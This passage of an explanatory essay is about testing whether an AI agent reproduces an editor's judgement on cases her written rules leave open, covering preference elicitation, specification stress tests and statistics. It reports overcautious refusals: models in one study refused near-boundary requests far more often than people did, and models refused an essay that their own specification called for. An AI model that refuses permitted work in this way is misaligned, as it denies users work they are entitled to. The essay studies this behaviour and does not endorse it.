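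DiSorbo and colleagues also varied how far each case went beyond the rule, using ten levels in each of six scenarios. Most people (59.6%) approved a delivery 0.01 miles outside the permitted radius, but 90.6% refused one 15 miles outside it. The models' refusals depended much less on the distance. OpenAI's models refused significantly more often than people in all 60 combinations of scenario and level, and Google's did so in 48. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be more flexible.

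The editor could use the same design, judging versions of one briefing at 810, 860, 950 and 1,200 words. The length at which she starts to reject them is more informative than a single verdict at 860. She should not assume that she agrees with the majority, since about 40% of people refused the delivery just outside the radius.

Two briefings that differ in one feature, such as a rhetorical question, can reveal a standard nobody thought to list. If the editor accepts one and rejects the other, either the question made the difference or she was inconsistent. If she accepts both, she may still dislike the question, but not enough to reject the briefing. Asking which she prefers is therefore better than asking whether she accepts each one.

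### Finding open cases

The editor can find test cases most easily in her archive, by looking for briefings she accepted even though they broke a rule and briefings she rejected even though they broke none. For each one, she can ask what would have reversed her verdict.

The critical decision method gives such questions more structure. Robert Hoffman, Beth Crandall and Nigel Shadbolt described it in 1998 as a way to interview experts about particular incidents. The expert chooses a difficult case she handled herself, and the interviewer takes her through it several times. They establish what happened and when she had to decide something, then discuss what she noticed at each of those points. Finally, the interviewer asks what she would have done if some detail had been different. The method is a form of cognitive task analysis, which Kassis (2026) describes in *MIMEO* as a way to represent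 the cues and decisions behind skilled work.

Every what-if question produces a new case. An interviewer could ask the editor how she would judge the buried briefing if the winter range had been 200 kilometres, enough for the longest route, or if the trial had appeared in the third sentence, or if the office had already signed the contract. The editor should have the original briefing in front of her, because she may misremember why it troubled her.

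Her archive contains only situations that have already arisen, but a language model can invent others. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, had GPT-4 question people about their preferences for up to five minutes. It made up borderline examples for them to judge in one version, asked yes-or-no questions in another, and asked open questions in a third. GPT-4 then predicted each person's answers to new cases. The 388 participants were divided among three tasks: recommending articles, deciding which email addresses a program should accept, and judging when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread.

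In six of ten comparisons, the questioning methods predicted people's answers better than their own written descriptions did. Yes-or-no questions did better than the descriptions in every task, though the study was too small to establish this for the moral task. For email addresses, predictions based on the written descriptions were slightly worse than predictions made with no information about the person. This may have been noise, but some people had described preferences they did not follow. One wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk" and later accepted one ending in ".edu". An editor who knows her trade should make fewer such mistakes, but the example is a good reason to ask her for verdicts on cases as well as rules.

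An answer can also suggest a pair of test cases. One participant saw no problem with stealing a loaf from a large company to feed a family, but objected to stealing it to get back at the company. Similarly, the editor might accept a missing source if the agent looked and couldn't find one, but object if it never looked.

Later systems choose their questions in other ways. *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025) describes STaR-GATE, which trains a model to ask more useful questions, and PEBOL, which uses a statistical method to decide what to ask next. In *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (2026), a model sees example scenarios without the right answers. It questions the user until it has enough information or runs out of turns, then converts the user's answers into rules. Some questioning of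 this kind seems necessary. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025) found that models often had near-perfect success rates when a user volunteered comments on their summaries, but argues that real users rarely stay so engaged.

*Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (2025) has the model consider many possible readings of a task before it asks anything, which helps it choose a more informative question. Suppose eight readings of the editor's word limit fit all her past verdicts and are equally likely. A new briefing that four readings would accept and four would reject yields one bit of information, so three briefings that each halve the remaining readings could identify the right one. A briefing that only one of the eight would reject yields an average of 0.54 bits. This assumes that she judges consistently. If 8% of her verdicts are slips, there is a 22% chance that at least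 one of the three answers is wrong ($1 - 0.92^3$), so a few extra cases are worth the time.

### Stress tests of written specifications

Some AI companies face the editor's problem on a larger scale because they publish long specifications of how their models should behave. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for cases that such specifications do not settle. They drew pairs from a list of 3,307 values and had models write requests in which the two values conflict. In one request, a user about to address a board asks for a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will cut costs by half.

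Twelve models answered more than 300,000 of these requests. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value, and the spread of the scores measured how much the twelve models disagreed. They disagreed markedly on more than 70,000 requests.

Zhang and colleagues then had three judge models check the answers of five OpenAI models against OpenAI's specification. The judges found fault with all five answers on 0.7% of the requests where the answers were most alike, and on 9.7% of those where they differed most. If several different answers all fail, there may be no answer that satisfies the whole specification. But the models also differ in their training, so disagreement alone does not prove that the specification is flawed.

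Sometimes the models gave different answers that all passed. When asked how to build tools for self-defence, all the models refused to explain how to make a firearm, but only some suggested safer alternatives. The judges rated all the answers as compliant because the specification was not detailed enough to distinguish the more helpful answers from bare refusals. The editor's checklist has the same limitation if two briefings both score 1 but she strongly prefers one.

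The judges agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.42 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). They often read the same principle differently. For example, one request was for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change. One judge accepted the resulting curriculum because it contained nothing false, while another considered the omission a breach of factual accuracy.

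The editor could give several models her instruction file and the same assignments, and keep the assignments on which they make different choices. This would find gaps with little effort, but it would miss cases where the models all agree but she disagrees with them. Zhang and colleagues found a similar case, in which every OpenAI model refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, even though, by the researchers' reading, the specification's principles on presenting any point of view required the models to write it.

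### Running the test

Each case needs an assignment, its source material and two finished briefings that resolve the difficulty in different ways. The editor and the agent each choose one, and a program shuffles the order so that neither benefits from a habit of choosing the first.

The editor should choose between the two briefings before she rereads her rules, because otherwise she may grade them against the checklist. She also should not know which briefing the agent chose or what the case is supposed to test. If she helped write the cases, she can wait a few weeks and have an assistant mix them with ordinary ones.

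She gives her reasons only after she has recorded her choice, so that looking for a defensible reason does not influence the choice. The reasons may be inaccurate, but they are useful for teaching the agent. DiSorbo and colleagues found that fine-tuning on people's explanations brought models closer to human decisions than fine-tuning on yes-or-no answers alone. Fifty explanations were enough to improve OpenAI's models even on unrelated scenarios. Telling a model to reason by an ethical theory, such as virtue ethics, hardly helped.

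The editor should get some cases again later, without warning. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) questioned the same people in ten sessions over two weeks about who should receive a kidney, changing only the order of the questions. It warns that an AI tool may fail to match people's values if their answers are unstable and its developers ask only once. The editor doesn't need to judge every case ten times, but she needs enough repeats to estimate how often she agrees with herself.

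Both the editor and the agent should also be able to answer that the case needs discussion. Without that option, a model may choose one meaning of an ambiguous term and not mention the others. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes this danger in legal interpretation, where courts must decide, for example, whether an ambulance counts as a vehicle. If the agent asks what "primary source" means in a case where the editor also hesitates, it has done well, and she should count that separately from its matches and misses.

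An agent that picks the right briefing from a pair might not write that briefing itself. For some test cases, the agent should therefore get only the assignment and the sources, and write the briefing from those. Someone who does not know the editor's choice can then record which way the agent resolved the difficulty.

The editor should also test the same model without her instruction file, using a new session for each case. Otherwise, she might credit the file with choices the model would have made anyway. She should check that the agent opened the file. When Kassis installed four SKILL.md files that the agent could open if it judged them relevant, it did so in only 5 of 16 runs.

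Once the editor turns the lesson of a case into a rule, she should retire the case from this test. If she adds a rule that advice on leasing is welcome, the same briefing only tests whether the agent follows that rule. She can keep it in a separate set for that purpose. The new rule may be ambiguous, so she could have several models apply it to a few cases and revise the wording if they disagree. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports promising early results from a similar process that rewrites rules until models apply them more consistently.

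Retiring cases can change an agent's score even when the agent has not changed. If the agent matches the editor on 37 of 60 cases and she retires 12 of the 23 it missed, its score rises from 62% to 77% (37 of 48). To compare two versions of an agent, she has to give both the same cases. Goldfarb and colleagues aim to keep 65% of their test set fixed for this purpose and replace the rest as the field changes. They also keep the set unpublished so that companies cannot optimise for it. The editor can likewise store her cases where the agent cannot read them.

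### A test with no room for improvement

Kassis, who works at K-Dense, tried to measure whether a file can transfer an expert's judgement. The company's tool, mimeo, finds a named person's public work and compiles it into an AGENTS.md or SKILL.md file. Kassis tested the files mimeo compiled for four machine-learning researchers, with Claude Sonnet 5 as the agent.

The main test of judgement used 16 new scenarios, each requiring a decision based on a principle from one researcher's work. In one, the agent had to choose between continuing to tune a failing 100-layer network and trying the kind of redesign Kaiming He is known for. The test compared five conditions: no file, a one-line instruction to act like the expert, a profile that a model had written from memory, the mimeo file, and passages from a keyword search of the same sources. Four models graded the answers against a key that required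 both the expected choice and the expert's particular reasoning.

Every condition scored between 94% and 100%, where 94% means one miss in 16 scenarios. The agent without a file already gave the expected answer almost every time, so no file could have improved its score much. Kassis concludes that the test provides no evidence about whether judgement transferred. A test with planted engineering problems had the same defect, with scores of 94% to 97% in every condition.

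The mimeo files helped with recall. The agent answered all 20 questions, mostly about obscure quotations, when it had a file, and at most ten without access to the sources. But Kassis had drawn the questions from the material used to build the files, so a perfect score was almost guaranteed. Similarly, the editor's agent might be able to recite her rules without being any better at cases they do not settle.

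Kassis also had four judge models compare 112 pairs of answers and say which sounded more like the expert. One answer in each pair came from the agent with the mimeo file, and the other from the agent with the one-line instruction or the profile written from memory. The mimeo answers received between 37% and 51% of the votes, depending on the judge. Two judges significantly preferred the other answers, and two found no difference. Kassis hypothesises that a judge may recognise a stereotype of the expert that it shares with the model that wrote the answer. The experts took no part, so nobody could say which judges were right. The editor can judge for herself what sounds like her, and should not leave that to a judge model.

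For her own test, she needs cases where her choice differs from the model's default. Let $d$ be the share of cases on which she and the model without her file choose differently. The model already matches her on the other $1-d$, so the file can raise the share of matches by at most $d$. In a test of 16 cases, a perfect file would add about half a match if $d$ is 3%, and could add eight if $d$ is 50%. Kassis recommends that the next study use decisions where the expert's documented view differs from the model's default, with raters who know the expert's work.

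Suppose the model picks almost at random on difficult cases, and the editor keeps only the ones it got wrong. If she uses those same answers as the comparison, the model scores zero without her file. With the file, it would get about half of the cases right by luck, and the file would seem to have helped a great deal. To avoid this, she can use one set of answers to choose the cases, then run the model again, with and without the file, for the test itself. She should also keep some cases where she agrees with the default, because a file might make the agent depart from it too often.

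### A worked result

Suppose the editor tests her agent on 60 cases the rules do not settle, with two possible choices in each. The agent makes the same choice as she does in 37 cases, and the same model without her file does so in 36. When she decides some of the cases again later, she makes the same choice 85% of the time.

The agent's score is 37/60, or 62%. A common way to calculate a 95% interval for such a score is Wilson's formula:

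$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

With $\hat p = 37/60$, $n = 60$ and $z = 1.96$, the interval runs from about 49% to 73%. It just includes 50%, the expected score from guessing. The interval is valid only if the cases are independent, so ten versions of the word-limit problem should not count as ten separate cases.

To judge the file, she has to compare the two sets of choices case by case. The totals of 37 and 36 could arise in very different ways:

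| | If the file changed one choice | If the file changed 23 choices |
|---|---|---|
| Both matched her | 36 | 25 |
| Only the agent with the file matched her | 1 | 12 |
| Only the model without the file matched her | 0 | 11 |
| Neither matched her | 23 | 12 |

The agent hardly used the file in the left-hand column, whereas in the right-hand column the file changed many choices, almost as often for the worse as for the better. If the editor gets the second result, she should read the 11 cases where the file seems to have made the choice worse, since a badly worded rule may be the cause. She should also run each condition twice, because the model may change some of its choices even with the same instructions.

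Only the cases in the two middle rows help show which version is better. If the file made no difference to fidelity, each of those cases would be as likely to favour one version as the other. The exact McNemar test calculates how often coin tosses would give a split at least as uneven as the one observed. A split of 12 to 11 is no evidence of a difference. For a result to be significant at the usual 5% level, the version with the file would have to do better in at least 17 of the 23 cases, or in all of them if there were only six. Kassis used this test to compare the mimeo files with keyword search in the recall study. The mimeo files did better on every question where the two differed, but there were only three to five such questions, depending on the grader. Even five out of five gives a p-value of 0.063, which is not significant at the 5% level.

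The file may still be useful even if the totals differ only slightly. With 23 changed choices, the 95% interval for its effect runs from about 14 percentage points worse to 17 better. To find out, the editor would need more cases, preferably ones where she departs from the model's default.

Her self-agreement of 85% might suggest that no agent could score above 85%. But two of her own verdicts can differ because of a slip in either one, whereas a perfect agent makes no slips. If slips are independent and have probability $e$, as in the earlier example with a self-agreement of 82%, then $(1-e)^2 + e^2 = 0.85$, which gives $e \approx 0.08$. In 100 repeated cases, about eight first verdicts and eight second verdicts would be slips. They would rarely fall on the same case, so about 15 pairs would disagree. An agent that always followed her settled view would miss only the eight slips in one set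 of verdicts and score about 92%. In general, if $s$ is her self-agreement, the highest score to expect is

$$\frac{1+\sqrt{2s-1}}{2}$$

The 92% holds only if she is equally likely to slip on every case. Suppose instead she is consistent on 70% of the cases and chooses at random on the other 30%. Her self-agreement would still be 85% (70% plus half of 30%), but a perfect agent could match her only half the time on the random cases, so it would also score 85%. If no case has a slip rate above one half, a self-agreement of 85% puts the highest possible score between 85% and 92%. She is most likely to waver on open cases, so the true figure may well be near the lower end.

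Slips can also lower an imperfect agent's score. If the agent matches her settled view with probability $q$, and its errors are independent of her slips, it matches one of her verdicts with probability

$$m = q(1-e) + (1-q)e$$

Solving for $q$ with $m = 0.617$ gives 0.64, so her inconsistency accounts for only about two percentage points of the agent's shortfall. Most of the gap between 62% and 92% comes from choices that really differ from hers.

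The self-agreement figure is uncertain. If it comes from 17 matches in 20 repeated cases, its 95% interval is 64% to 95%, and the corresponding highest score ranges from 76% to 97%. Repeating all 60 cases would narrow the interval and show her which cases she cannot decide consistently.

### Unusual cases and newly made standards

The agent's overall performance depends partly on how common open cases are, so its score on those cases alone is not an estimate of how well it does in general. Suppose it matches the editor on 95% of ordinary assignments and 62% of open ones. If open cases make up 5% of her work, it matches her on about 93% of all assignments. If they make up 30%, it matches her on about 85%. She can estimate the share of open cases by taking 100 recent assignments at random and counting those her rules left open. She can't estimate it from test cases that someone invented or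 selected for difficulty.

Model-generated cases can also be odd in ways that real assignments never are, and an agent might fail on them without ever causing her trouble. She can discard any case she can't imagine receiving, but rarity alone is a poor reason to discard one. Few briefings may contain a finding that would reverse the decision, but if the agent hides such a finding, the city could end up with forty buses that can't complete their routes.

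The questions may also create the standards they are supposed to reveal, much as people's criteria drift while they grade. Li and colleagues tested for this by comparing participants who had answered the model's questions with others who had only written a description of their preferences. The two groups judged the test cases in much the same way. But both groups had just spent time thinking about their preferences, so the comparison doesn't show how people would have judged the cases without any prompting. It also used the share of people who answered yes on each test case, which would stay the same if equal numbers changed their minds in each direction.

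The editor can test whether explaining her choices changes her standard. After choosing in every case, she explains her reasons for a random half. If she later reverses many more of the choices she explained than of the others, giving reasons has probably changed her standard. If she reverses few in either half, the explanations probably had little effect, although reading the cases may have affected both halves.

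A standard she forms during the test can still be useful. Before the question about leasing, she may have had no view on advice clients didn't ask for, and her answer gives the agent something to follow from then on. But she can't fairly count the agent's earlier choice as a miss if she had no standard at the time. She should keep her first choices, report separately the cases where she later changed her mind, and record the date she settled each one.
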